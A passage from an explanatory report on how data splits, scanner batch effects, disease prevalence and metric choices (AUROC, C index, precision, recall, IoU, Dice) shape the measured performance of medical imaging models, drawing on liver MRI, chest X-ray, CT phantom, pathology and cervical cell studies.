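| B1 | Siemens, 3 T | 230 | 17% | 61% |
| B2 | Siemens, 1.5 T | 73 | 7% | 52% |

By Polak and colleagues' formula, predicting from the scanner alone would give an AUROC of 0.61 for cirrhosis and 0.66 for substantial fibrosis on the pooled examinations.

The audit compares two kinds of model. One is a deep network that takes 24 slices of the liver from the last contrast-enhanced series as input. The other is a random forest that uses 198 numbers describing the liver's shape, brightness and texture (radiomic features), calculated from up to seven series. Pritha and colleagues scored these models with pooled five-fold cross-validation that ignored the scanner, with folds balanced for scanner and stage, and with each scanner left out in turn.

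### A concordance index that ignores the scanner

They decided against AUROC as the main measure. Scanner B2 had only five patients without substantial fibrosis, so its AUROC for that question would depend on five people, and a pooled AUROC can rise just because a model separates scanners with different patients. They instead gave each patient a risk score, the predicted probability of substantial fibrosis plus that of cirrhosis, and calculated

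within-scanner C index = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

A pair of patients counts only if both were imaged on the same scanner and have different stages. The pair is correctly ordered if the patient with the higher stage has the higher risk score.

In a constructed example, scanner A has patients at stages 4, 2 and 1 with risk scores of 1.6, 1.1 and 1.2, and scanner B1 has patients at stages 3 and 1 with scores of 0.5 and 0.3. The index compares only patients from the same scanner, which gives three pairs at A and one at B1. The only mistake is that A's stage 1 patient ranks above its stage 2 patient, so the index is 3/4. The model scores everyone at A higher than everyone at B1, but this doesn't affect the index. A model that recognised only the scanner would give both patients in every pair the same score, for an index of 0.5.

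The index uses every patient and all four stages, and scanners with more patients count for more because they supply more pairs. Pritha and colleagues chose it as their main measure before calculating it for any model, so its results could not have influenced their choice, although they had already seen some of the AUROCs.

### The error that pooled folds hid

On scanner B2, the random forest's AUROC for cirrhosis was 0.726 with pooled folds but 0.171 when it was trained only on scanners A and B1. Chance can't plausibly produce a score that far below 0.5 on 73 patients, so the model had learned a real relationship that was reversed on B2.

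Pritha and colleagues traced the cause to the step that cuts the liver out of each scan. Their program positioned the cropping box from one corner, and for some image orientations the box missed the liver entirely. In 115 of the 460 examinations (25%), the crop was empty and 189 of the 198 features defaulted to zero.

On scanners A and B1, 74 of the 93 patients with empty crops had cirrhosis (80%), compared with 200 of all 387 patients on those scanners (52%). On B2, none of the 22 patients with empty crops had cirrhosis. A forest trained on A and B1 could therefore learn that a row of zeros means cirrhosis, which was wrong for all 22 of those patients on B2.

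That rule explains nearly all of the strange score. B2 had 38 patients with cirrhosis and 35 without, and all 22 empty crops came from patients without it. Suppose a model rated those 22 as the most likely to have cirrhosis and could not tell the other patients apart. Among pairs of one patient with cirrhosis and one without, it would get every pair that included one of the 22 wrong and half of the rest right, for an AUROC of (13 × 0.5) / 35, or 0.19.

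Pooled folds hid the reversal because most of B2's empty crops were in the training data each time. The forest could learn that zeros made cirrhosis more likely on two scanners and less likely on the third. It could probably tell the scanners apart, since nine features survived the error and some of those depend on raw brightness, which varies between scanners.

| Forest's AUROC for cirrhosis on B2 | Pooled folds | B2 left out |
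|---|---|---|
| With the empty crops | 0.726 | 0.171 |
| After the repair | 0.568 | 0.519 |

The repair lowered the pooled score by 0.158, so the bug had been helping. The gap between the two splits shrank from 0.555 to 0.049, but mainly because there was little left to lose: neither repaired score is much better than guessing. (For substantial fibrosis the repaired forest scored 0.850 and 0.826 on B2, which looks far better and rests on those five patients.)

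To test whether pooled folds would miss other errors, Pritha and colleagues deliberately damaged the repaired features. They zeroed or shifted the features of 10%, 25% or 50% of one scanner's examinations, chosen either at random or more often from patients at higher stages. Across the 24 settings, the C index changed by at most 0.013 under pooled folds, but fell by up to 0.090 when the scanner with damaged features was left out of training.

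Part of that contrast comes from averaging, because the pooled figure covers all three scanners and two of them were undamaged. When the team zeroed a random half of one scanner's examinations, that scanner's own C index fell by 0.048 under pooled folds and by 0.041 with the scanner left out. Reporting scores per scanner would therefore have revealed the error under either split. The errors that pooled folds hide are those linked to disease stage. In one setting, such damage raised the damaged scanner's C index by 0.046 under pooled folds.

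### Level on known scanners, apart on a new one

After the crops were repaired, the two models performed about equally well on scanners that had supplied training data. The figures below are within-scanner C indices, and the middle column comes from the folds balanced for scanner and stage.

| Model | Test scanner in the training data | Test scanner left out | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 0.750 | 0.646 | 0.104 |
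| Radiomic forest | 0.723 | 0.561 | 0.162 |
| Average of the two | 0.754 | 0.625 | 0.129 |

On known scanners, the forest trailed the network by 0.027, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19), and its AUROCs over all patients were slightly higher than the network's. Combining the two gave the best result. A team that tested only on known scanners would probably have chosen the combination, or the forest, which takes little compute to train. On an unseen scanner, the forest trailed by 0.085 (p = 0.003), and adding it to the network made the results slightly worse. From known to unseen scanners, the forest's score fell by 0.059 more than the network's (95% interval 0.007 to 0.110).

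The averages hide large differences between scanners, which the AUROCs for cirrhosis make plain.

| Test scanner | Network, scanner known | Network, left out | Forest, scanner known | Forest, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.843 | 0.571 | 0.816 | 0.568 |
| B1 | 0.785 | 0.678 | 0.762 | 0.603 |
| B2 | 0.587 | 0.717 | 0.635 | 0.519 |

Both models lost about 0.25 or more on scanner A. It is the only Philips machine, so leaving it out meant training only on Siemens images. The network's score fell less than half as much on B1, even though leaving out B1 left only 230 examinations for training, compared with 303 when A was left out, so a smaller training set does not explain the network's larger fall on A.

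The network's score on B2 rose when B2 was left out of training. Pritha and colleagues give the likely reason, which is that they had developed the network's recipe on these same 460 examinations, training on A and B1 and checking on B2. They had in effect already tuned it to do well on B2. The score is also unstable, with single training runs ranging from 0.475 to 0.726. The 0.717 in the table comes from averaging the predictions of three runs. The conclusion is the same if B2 is dropped from the comparison, with the network scoring 0.644 and the forest 0.562.

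Adding 40 labelled examinations from the new scanner to the training data recovered much of the forest's lost performance. Its AUROC for substantial fibrosis on A rose from 0.566 to 0.773. For cirrhosis, it rose from 0.576 to 0.693 on B1 and by less on B2, from 0.533 to 0.595.

### Recognising the scanner, and trying to hide it

A random forest could identify which of the three scanners produced an examination from any of the representations that Pritha and colleagues tried. It was right 95.7% of the time using radiomic features and 97.0% using features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder. Using the deep network's features, it was right 83.9% of the time, even though that network had never trained on scanner B2. Always guessing scanner B1 would be right half the time.

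A random forest could still identify the scanner after harmonisation, with an AUROC of 1.000 after the team standardised every radiomic feature within each scanner and 0.999 after ComBat. In the same team's test on lymph-node slides, a classifier could not recognise the hospital after standardisation. This may be because the slide test used a linear classifier, which can fail when feature averages are equal across hospitals, while a random forest can also use the shape of each feature's distribution and the way features combine.

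Harmonisation also did little to improve scores on an unseen scanner. The forest's C index was 0.561 on raw features, 0.559 after standardising and 0.584 after ComBat. Logistic regression, a simpler classifier, reached 0.643 with ComBat, level with the deep network. However, the team chose that combination after seeing results for each scanner and doesn't count it as a finding.

Pritha and colleagues had also planned three changes to the deep network before training any of the modified versions. Feeding it extra MRI series lowered its C index on unseen scanners from 0.646 to 0.562. Varying the brightness, blur and noise of the training images lowered it to 0.609. Training the network to conceal the scanner left the C index almost unchanged at 0.640, although this change did the most to make the scanner harder to recognise. Across 13 representations, how easily a forest classifier could identify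 the scanner didn't predict how well the model transferred to unseen scanners (rank correlation −0.37, p = 0.21). A sample of 13 is too small to rule out a moderate relationship, but a low scanner-recognition score is weak evidence that a model will transfer well.

Pritha and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. They had one dataset from three scanners and no outside group of patients. Because they had developed their recipes on the same examinations, no scanner was entirely new to them, and B2 was the least new. The program that outlines the liver had been given images from every scanner, though never a fibrosis label. The harmonisation methods needed a batch of unlabelled examinations from the new scanner. Even the best planned model, at 0.646, ordered only about two pairs in three correctly on an unseen scanner.

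### When the source gives away the label

In the liver data, the scanner was a modest clue to the stage. Two experiments on children's chest X-rays involve almost perfect clues. Both use a collection released by Kermany and colleagues, which contains X-rays of healthy children and children with pneumonia.

Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, report the file-only result described earlier, a balanced accuracy of 0.992 in five-fold cross-validation on the training images and 0.496 on the official test images. The healthy and pneumonia training images had evidently been processed differently, and cross-validation put both kinds of processing in the training and held-out parts of every split.

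They also tested whether the official test images look different from the training images, by training a classifier to tell them apart using features from a standard image network. Its AUROC was 0.697, or 0.898 when they used only healthy children. As a control, they tried to separate their own training and validation sets, which came from the same pool, and got 0.542. They found no near-duplicates between training and test images, so copies don't explain the pattern. The official split behaves much like a batch-separated one, though the released records don't show what separates the two parts.

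The networks trained on the pixels made most of their errors on healthy test images. The one with the best AUROC, a vision transformer, caught 99.6% of the pneumonia cases but wrongly flagged about 37% of the healthy children. These errors were on the images that differ most from the training pool, which is consistent with a batch effect but doesn't prove one.

Other teams have merged the official sets and split them again at random. Vangala and colleagues list two accuracies from such splits, 0.937 and 0.988, beside the 0.858 of their own vision transformer on the official test set. The three models also differ in design and training, so the gap of 0.08 to 0.13 doesn't isolate the effect of the split, although its direction is what the file experiment would lead one to expect. No one has tested whether any of these networks used traces of the file processing.

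In *Generalizability of Machine Learning Models*, Maleki, Ovens and colleagues (2022) deliberately combined two datasets so that each image's diagnosis matched its source. They took the pneumonia images from the children's collection and the healthy images from a set of adult X-rays that the Radiological Society of North America published for a contest. A network trained and tested on this mixture had 99.7% accuracy, 97.9% precision and 99.5% recall.

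They next tested the network on images of healthy children from the same collection as the pneumonia images. It classified 3.86% of them correctly, or about 52 of 1,349. A model that had learned to answer "pneumonia" for any image of a child would score about this low. A map of the pixels that influenced the network's answers highlighted the skeleton and the position of the body much more than the lungs.

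Maleki and colleagues call this a batch effect. Strictly, much of it is biology, because children's bodies differ from adults', though the two collections also came from different machines. The practical problem is the same, and here no choice of split would have exposed it. Each collection supplied only one label, so leaving out either one would leave a training set in which every patient had the same diagnosis. Only new images, with both labels from one source, could show what the network had learned. (The design is less far-fetched than it sounds. A review that Maleki and colleagues cite found COVID-19 studies that had paired adult patients with healthy children.)

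### One artificial liver, thirteen CT scanners

Every comparison so far mixes differences between machines with differences between patients. Amirian, Bach and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization*, removed the differences between patients by using a phantom, an object that stands in for a body. It was printed on paper in iodine ink from a real person's CT scan, and its liver contains two cysts, a metastasis, a benign blood-vessel tumour and two areas of normal tissue.

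The team scanned it on 13 machines from four manufacturers at eight Swiss centres, with settings as similar as the machines allowed and ten repeat scans at each dose. This produced 268 image series at the dose they used for the main comparison. Any difference between two series comes from the scanner, the reconstruction software or random noise.

The researchers cut small blocks from the six regions and described each block in three ways: with radiomic features, with a small network trained on CT images of normal organs, and with SwinUNETR, a larger network pretrained on 3D CT scans. A classifier then predicted which of the four kinds of tissue each block showed. They tested it with ordinary ten-fold cross-validation, which put scans from every scanner in both the training and the test data, and by holding out one scanner at a time, for 13 rounds.

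Amirian and colleagues plotted the features for a single cyst and found that the points grouped strikingly by manufacturer and scanner. Their classifiers were still nearly perfect, both in ten-fold cross-validation and on scanners absent from training. Accuracy was higher in cross-validation, with the widest gap for SwinUNETR, but they found no significant loss on the unseen scanners. The features differed more between tissues than between scanners, so the scanner effect did little harm.

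The test was also easy for other reasons. There was only one liver, so the same cysts and the same metastasis appeared in the training and test data under both splits. A model can succeed on such data by recognising six particular patches of tissue, whereas a hospital needs it to recognise metastases it has never seen. Some of the scanners were also alike. Six of the 13 were Siemens machines, and two of those models appeared at two hospitals each, so when one of these scanners was left out, the same model was still in the training data. The team warns that scans from one manufacturer resemble each other enough to bias a comparison, and that resampling every scan to the same voxel size was itself a basic form of harmonisation.

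They also varied the number of training scanners from one to twelve, always testing on a scanner not used in training. Accuracy on the unseen scanner rose with the number of training scanners, even though every scan was of the same, unchanging liver.

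## Do accuracy, precision, recall and IoU change by the same amount?

No, and they can move in opposite directions. On the colon slides that Fan and colleagues split three ways, scores were lower under the separated split than under the random one, by 0.23 for precision, 0.28 for accuracy, 0.29 for recall and 0.31 for IoU. On their rectal MRI scans, switching from the random to the separated split raised precision by 0.08, lowered recall by 0.08 and barely changed accuracy. Some of these differences come from worse models and some from how the metrics are calculated. A different test set can have a different share of diseased patients, or images with more background, which affects each metric differently.

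### The share of patients with the disease

Suppose a model has a recall of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.9 at every hospital. Specificity is the share of healthy patients that the model does not flag, TN / (TN + FP). The table shows the model's scores on 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals, one where half the patients have the disease and one where a tenth do.

| Diseased patients | TP | FN | FP | TN | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | IoU |
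|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (50%) | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 100 (10%) | 90 | 10 | 90 | 810 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.47 |

The model is equally good at both hospitals. At the second one it has fewer diseased patients to find and more healthy ones to flag by mistake, so half of its positive calls are wrong. Writing π for the prevalence (the share of patients with the disease), the general formulas are

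precision = recall × π / [recall × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

IoU = recall × π / [π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

accuracy = recall × π + specificity × (1 − π)

Accuracy stayed at 0.90 in the example only because recall and specificity are equal. With a recall of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, accuracy would fall from 0.80 to 0.72. Recall, balanced accuracy and AUROC don't depend on prevalence, though they can change with case severity.

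Batch-separated splits often change prevalence a lot. *Cyst-X* (Pan, Durak and colleagues, 2025) collected pancreas MRI from seven centres to predict which patients have a cyst at high risk of becoming cancer. Among patients with T2-weighted scans, 16 of 187 (9%) were high-risk at Northwestern University, compared with 16 of 23 (70%) at the centre with the highest share. A model with a recall and specificity of 0.9 at both centres would have a precision of 0.46 at the first and 0.95 at the second.

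Readers can separate the effect of prevalence from a real loss in performance if a study reports recall, precision and prevalence for both splits. Suppose recall is 0.90 in both, but precision falls from 0.90 under a random patient split, where half the patients are diseased, to 0.45 at an unseen hospital, where a tenth are. A model with unchanged recall and specificity would have a precision of 0.50 at the unseen hospital, so the change in prevalence accounts for 0.40 of the 0.45 fall. The remaining 0.05 corresponds to a drop in specificity from 0.90 to 0.88.

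Low prevalence can also give a nearly useless model high accuracy. When Pan and colleagues trained a network without Northwestern's data and tested it on Northwestern's patients, accuracy was 0.856 and specificity 0.924, but recall was 0.125. The network found two of the 16 high-risk patients and wrongly flagged 13 of the other 171, for a precision of 0.13 and an IoU of 0.07. Flagging nobody would have given a higher accuracy, 0.914.

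### Background pixels

In segmentation, the tumour's share of the image takes the place of prevalence, and it is often tiny. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, 200 of them tumour, and a model misses 100 of the tumour pixels and wrongly marks 50 healthy ones. The table compares this model with a worse one and with an empty outline.

| Outline | TP | FN | FP | TN | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | IoU |
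|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 100 | 100 | 50 | 9,750 | 0.985 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Worse model | 50 | 150 | 50 | 9,750 | 0.980 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Empty | 0 | 200 | 0 | 9,800 | 0.980 | undefined | 0 | 0 |

IoU halves between the first two rows, while accuracy falls by 0.005. Accuracy also depends on how much background the image includes. Adding 10,000 background pixels, all correctly left unmarked, would raise the first model's accuracy to 0.993 and leave the other three measures unchanged. A scanner with a wider field of view can therefore raise pixel accuracy even if the outlines don't change.

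Precision, recall and IoU leave out true negatives, and so does Dice, an overlap measure common in medical imaging. *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (2025) notes that a classifier that labels everything as background gets a Dice score of zero.

### Converting F1 to IoU

Dice is the same quantity as F1, and *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) describes it as by far the most widely used measure in medical image analysis. For a single image, either score can be calculated from the other. Let E = FP + FN, the number of wrong pixels. The F1 formula simplifies to 2TP / (2TP + E), so

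2 − F1 = (2TP + 2E) / (2TP + E)

F1 / (2 − F1) = 2TP / (2TP + 2E) = TP / (TP + E) = IoU

In the background example, F1 is 200/350, or 0.571, and 0.571/1.429 gives the IoU of 0.40.

F1 and IoU always rank two outlines of the same image the same way, but they don't fall by the same amount. When F1 is above about 0.59, a small drop in F1 means a larger drop in IoU. For example, when F1 falls from 0.95 to 0.90, IoU falls from 0.90 to 0.82. Below 0.59, IoU drops less than F1. When F1 falls from 0.35 to 0.30, IoU falls only from 0.21 to 0.18. Reporting IoU instead of F1 will therefore tend to show a larger gap between splits if the model is good, and a smaller gap if it is poor.

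Averages over images don't obey the formula. Suppose model X has F1 scores of 1.0 and 0.3 on two images, and model Y scores 0.7 on both. Y has the better average F1, 0.70 against 0.65. But X's IoU scores are 1.0 and 0.18, for an average of 0.59, while Y's are both 0.54. The formula applied to X's average F1 would give 0.48, well below the true 0.59. The average IoU is never lower than the converted average F1, and the gap grows as the scores become more scattered. (Medians do convert, apart from a small error when the number of images is even, because the formula keeps the images in the same order.)

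Studies also differ in how they compute IoU over a set of images. *From Formulas to Protocols* (Pang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes the average of the images' IoUs from a pooled IoU, which is the total overlap across all images divided by the total union. It points out that the choice can change both scores and rankings. According to *RankSEG-RMA* (2025), pooling favours large objects because they supply most of the pixels.

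Pooling the pixels from all tumours before calculating IoU can hide most of a drop between splits. For example, a model might find 900 pixels of a 1,000-pixel tumour under both splits, and 80 pixels of a 100-pixel tumour under a random split but only 10 under a separated split. If it marks no pixels outside the tumours, the average IoU per tumour falls from 0.85 to 0.50, while the pooled IoU falls only from 0.89 to 0.83.

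### The CohortFinder scores, measure by measure

Fan and colleagues counted pixels for the kidney and rectum and patches for the colon, then averaged the scores over images. These results are for the other folds and come from the 2023 preprint.

| Task | Split | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney | Separated | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Kidney | Random | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
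| Kidney | Balanced | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Colon | Separated | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Colon | Random | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Colon | Balanced | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Rectum | Separated | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| Rectum | Random | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| Rectum | Balanced | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.51 |

In the rectum task, accuracy is between 0.95 and 0.97 under every split, although the predicted outlines overlap the true tumour by only about half. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that the tumour covers 5% to 7% of the pixels. A prediction that marked no tumour at all would then have an accuracy of 0.93 to 0.95, so accuracy is almost no help in comparing the splits.

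In the colon task, accuracy fell about as much as IoU did. By the same rough calculation, cancer made up around 60% of the patches, so easy background patches raised accuracy much less. In the test where one model missed 98% of the cancer patches, accuracy was 0.12.

In the colon results, the separated split's average F1 of 0.54 converts to an IoU of 0.37, but the actual average IoU was 0.46 because the scores varied so much from slide to slide. For the random split, the converted figure is 0.72 and the actual average is 0.77. The variation under the separated split makes its average IoU look slightly less bad than its average F1 would suggest.

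For the kidney, precision hardly changed, and the small fall in IoU came from lower recall. Most of the fall came from testing on one group of patients. Models trained on the other two groups had a recall of 0.82 and 0.87 on that group, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 in the other four tests. Precision was 0.92 to 0.94 in all six tests. The networks missed some tubules in that group but marked few things that weren't tubules.

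For the rectum, precision and recall change in opposite directions between the splits, mostly because one random-split model drew its outlines too large. The other two random-split models average 0.69 for both measures, close to the separated split's precision of 0.69 and recall of 0.66. On the external patients, the oversized outlines lowered that model's IoU by 0.13 compared with the best random-split model (0.42 against 0.55), but lowered its accuracy by only 0.04 (0.94 against 0.98).

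### Marking too much or too little

Dividing recall by precision shows whether a model marks too much:

recall / precision = (TP + FP) / (TP + FN) = number marked / number truly positive

A recall-to-precision ratio of 2 means the model marks twice as many pixels, patches or patients as it should, and 0.5 means half as many. The ratio is only approximate when calculated from averaged scores. For the rectum model with the oversized outlines, it is 0.88/0.45, or about 2.

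In the colon task, whether the model marked too much or too little cancer depended on which group it had trained on. The model trained on group 1 had a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.33 on group 3, so it marked about half as much cancer as there was. The model trained on group 2 had a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.68 on the same slides, so it marked too much. On the external patients, the model trained on group 2 marked too little, with a precision of 0.45 and a recall of 0.26. The average precision of 0.66 and recall of 0.56 for the separated split combine these opposite errors.

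(The sample heat maps that Fan and colleagues printed don't settle the matter. The preprint's caption describes the separated model as marking too little tumour and the random one as marking too much, and the 2024 paper's caption reverses them.)

Models often err in one direction on unfamiliar images because developers choose the decision threshold using images from the training hospitals. A new stain or scanner can shift all the scores relative to that threshold without changing the AUROC, as with the tissue that stained 10 points darker. An upward shift causes more false alarms, and a downward shift causes more missed cases.

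Prevalence alone can also produce a high ratio of recall to precision. In the example with 10% diseased patients, the ratio is 1.8 even though the model works as well as before. Specificity helps distinguish the causes.

| Change at the new hospital | Likely cause | Would a new cut-off help? |
|---|---|---|
| Recall up, specificity down | Scores shifted up | Yes, a higher one |
| Recall down, specificity up | Scores shifted down | Yes, a lower one |
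| Both down | The model ranks cases less well | Only partly |
| Neither changed, precision down | Lower prevalence | It can only trade recall for precision |

Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026), in *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, measured how much of the drop in performance on a new scanner comes from the cut-off. They used 150 breast cancer cases, 50 from each of three scanners, and trained a small network to imitate a large pathology foundation model in telling dividing cells from lookalikes. They trained the network and chose its cut-off on images from two scanners, then tested it on the third.

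The small network's F1 on the unseen scanner averaged 0.725. Adding one constant to all its scores, which is equivalent to moving the cut-off, raised F1 to 0.762, a gain of 0.037 (95% interval 0.022 to 0.053). The constant was chosen to make the small network's predictions on unlabelled cells from the new scanner agree as closely as possible with the large model's. A cut-off chosen with the new scanner's labels did no better. The large model scored 0.814, so the cut-off explained a bit less than half of the gap between the two networks.

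On images from one scanner, the small network labeled 21% of the cells as dividing, but 35% actually were. Its recall could not have exceeded 0.60 even if all those labels had been correct.

Gao and colleagues also found that a change in training raised AUROC without clearly changing F1. Small networks trained to imitate a foundation model had an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894 on the unseen scanner, compared with 0.872 for one trained on expert labels. Their F1 scores differed from that network's by between −0.007 and +0.013, and every interval included zero. All these results come from one organ and three scanners, so the size of the cut-off effect may differ for other organs or scanners.

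Another way to correct for a new hospital is to estimate its prevalence from unlabelled images and adjust the classifier to match. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025) recommends this after experiments on 30 medical classification tasks, and reports that the estimates are accurate. Gao and colleagues found several standard estimators inaccurate, although they didn't test that study's workflow. On the scanner where 35% of the cells were dividing, the estimates were 4% to 9%. F1 across the three scanners was only 0.52 to 0.55 after the adjustment. Such estimators assume that each class still looks the same, so when a scanner lowers the classifier's scores for dividing cells, the estimated prevalence falls too. They suit a hospital with different patients and similar machines much better than one with an unfamiliar scanner.

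Accuracy and F1 alone may not show whether a model made more false positives or false negatives. *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (2026) describes a model that predicts how a tissue sample was preserved.

| Test slides | Scanner | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development centre | Leica | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| TCGA | Another Leica model | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
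| Augsburg | Philips | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Regensburg | 3DHISTECH | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

From the development centre to Regensburg, accuracy fell by 0.39 to 0.50, and F1 fell by 0.23 to 0.66. If the F1 is the usual two-class score, this combination is possible only when nearly all the correct predictions are positives. Either the model called almost every slide positive, or the test set had almost no negative slides. Precision and recall would show which of these happened. The fall in AUROC suggests that the model also ranked the slides less well, so a new cut-off could recover only part of the loss.

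### Outlines on images from unseen hospitals

Segmentation scores can remain nearly as high at new hospitals. Pan and colleagues tested a network that outlines the pancreas, first using cross-validation that mixed data from the seven centres, then leaving out each centre in turn.

| Measure | T1, centres mixed | T1, centre left out | T2, centres mixed | T2, centre left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
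| Dice (F1) | 0.868 | 0.863 | 0.896 | 0.893 |
| IoU | 0.773 | 0.766 | 0.817 | 0.812 |
| Precision | 0.866 | 0.863 | 0.907 | 0.902 |
| Recall | 0.878 | 0.873 | 0.891 | 0.891 |

No measure fell by more than 0.007. IoU fell slightly more than Dice, as the formula relating them predicts for scores this high. The differences between centres were much larger, with Dice on unseen T1 scans ranging from 0.777 to 0.893. The fall may be small partly because recognising the hospital doesn't help a network locate the pancreas.

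Dice can also change little when precision and recall move in opposite directions. For Northwestern's T2 scans, leaving the centre out of training lowered precision from 0.924 to 0.907 and raised recall from 0.929 to 0.938. The network marked slightly too much, but Dice fell only from 0.925 to 0.920.

A modest fall in Dice may come with a large rise in serious errors. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) reports results for a network that outlines skin lesions. Its average Dice was 0.883 on test images from the collection it was trained on and 0.862 on PH², a collection not used in training. The share of images with errors beyond the lesion's boundary zone rose from 40.3% to 59.0%. The PH² lesions are larger, and the network tended to draw their margins too far in. Dice also tends to be higher on larger lesions for an error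 of the same width, which may have kept the average up.

The loss was larger for strokes on CT scans without contrast, where early damage is faint. In *Ischemic Stroke Segmentation and Net Water Uptake Quantification on Multicenter Non-Contrast CT* (2026), a network had a median Dice of 0.45 on scans from Boston, which was not a source of its original training data. After further training on Boston scans, the median was 0.56. Because IoU always rises with Dice, these medians convert directly to IoU scores of about 0.29 and 0.39. The extra training may have taught the network how the Boston experts draw their outlines as well as what the scans look like, so some of the gain may not come from correcting batch effects.

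## Is the gap between two splits caused by leakage or by less varied training data?

Either leakage or less varied training data can cause the gap, and the two scores alone can't show which. Ghosh, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *When Cell Crops Share a Parent*, separated the two causes in an experiment on microscope images of cervical cells. Leakage explained the gap, and more varied training data made no measurable difference. Their result applies to splits by microscope field, and variety probably matters more in splits by hospital.

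### Why a lower score has two explanations

Suppose a model scores 0.90 on new patients from hospital E after training on data from hospitals A to E, and 0.80 after training on only A to D. Leaving out E changes the training data in two ways. The data no longer include images with E's colours and scanner, and they cover a narrower range of colours and scanners overall because they come from four hospitals instead of five.

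If familiarity with E produced the extra 0.10, either model should score about 0.80 at a sixth hospital. If the fifth hospital made the model better at handling any hospital, the model trained on all five could score above 0.80 at a sixth, and adding more hospitals might help again.

Keeping the training sets the same size doesn't show whether leakage or less varied training data caused the gap. Calle and colleagues equalised both size and disease rates in their chest X-ray experiment, but a network tested on an unseen collection had still trained on three collections instead of four. Li and Oluwadare similarly warn that their image-level and patient-level splits put different images in the training and test sets, so the difference in score is not purely the effect of having seen the patient before.

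### Counting siblings before training

Public collections of cervical smear images consist of small crops, each showing a cell, cut from a much smaller number of microscope fields or slides. Crops from the same field share its stain, lighting, focus and background, and sometimes pixels. After an image-level split, many test crops come from the same fields as training crops.

Ghosh and colleagues calculate how many. Suppose a field yielded k crops, and the split sends each crop to the test set independently with probability q. A crop in the test set has k − 1 siblings, and the probability that all of them are in the test set too is q^(k−1). Otherwise at least one is in the training set, so

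probability of a sibling in training = 1 − q^(k−1)

If a fifth of the crops are randomly assigned to the test set and the rest to the training set, the probability that a test crop has at least one crop from the same field in the training set is 1 − 0.2³, or 0.992, with four crops per field. With two crops per field, it is 0.8.

A collection's exposure is the average of this probability over its crops, so the average number of crops per field can be misleading. If ten fields have one crop each and ten have seven, the average is four crops per field, but only 87.5% of test crops can expect a sibling in training, because a crop that is alone in its field has no siblings.

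| Collection | Crops | Fields or slides | Test crops with a sibling in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIPaKMeD | 4,049 | 966 | 92.6% |
| Cx22 | 1,320 | 514 | 85.2% |
| CRIC | 11,534 | 400 | 99.97% |
| Herlev | 917 | 917 | 0% |

An image-level split also makes the training set more varied. A field is missing from training only if all its crops go to the test set, which has probability q^k, while a split that keeps fields whole leaves out a fraction q of them. The ratio is

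fields in training, crops split at random / fields in training, fields kept whole = average of (1 − q^k) over fields / (1 − q)

With k = 4 and q = 0.2, the ratio is 0.9984 / 0.8, so the image-level training set has 25% more fields. The increase is 18% for SIPaKMeD and 25% for CRIC. Splitting by whole field therefore removes both the siblings and some of the variety from the training set.

### How much the image-level split raised accuracy

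Ghosh and colleagues preregistered their study, fixing the hypotheses, splits and analysis code before training the first model. They trained twelve network designs on SIPaKMeD with twenty random seeds, and six designs on CRIC with ten seeds. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Collection | Crops split at random | Fields or slides kept whole | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
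| SIPaKMeD | 97.14% | 96.18% | 0.97 (0.59 to 1.39) |
| CRIC | 90.48% | 78.40% | 12.08 (11.16 to 12.99) |

On SIPaKMeD, the image-level split gave a quarter fewer errors than the other split, although the difference in accuracy was small. All twelve designs scored higher under the image-level split. Merging fields linked by near-duplicate images changed accuracy by only 0.03 points, so these near-duplicates did not cause the gap.

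The CRIC gap is twelve times larger, and larger than the differences between the network designs. CRIC has about 29 cells per slide, usually of several types, whereas a SIPaKMeD field has about four crops, all of one type. Balanced accuracy on CRIC fell even further, from 78.53% to 58.89%. A control with training sets of matched size gave almost the same gap, 12.11 points, but it didn't match which slides the training cells came from, so less varied training data could explain some of the gap. For example, if a few slides held most of the cells of a rare type, moving those slides to the test set would leave the network few examples of that type to train on.

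### Same number of crops, same number of fields

To separate the two causes on SIPaKMeD, Ghosh and colleagues fixed one test set per seed and changed only the training set. They randomly chose 30% of the fields with more than one crop and used half the crops from those fields, about 527, as the test set. They could then add the other half to the training set or leave it out.

| Training set | Crops | Fields | Siblings of the test crops |
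|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer fields, no siblings | 1,100 | 504 | None |
| Fewer fields, with siblings | 1,100 | 504 | Included |
| More fields, no siblings | 1,100 | 720 | None |
| More fields, with siblings | 1,100 | 720 | Included |

Each training set had 220 crops of each of the five cell types. When the team added the siblings, it removed crops from other fields to keep the numbers of crops and fields the same. It trained four network designs on each of the four sets, using ten seeds per design, for 160 runs.

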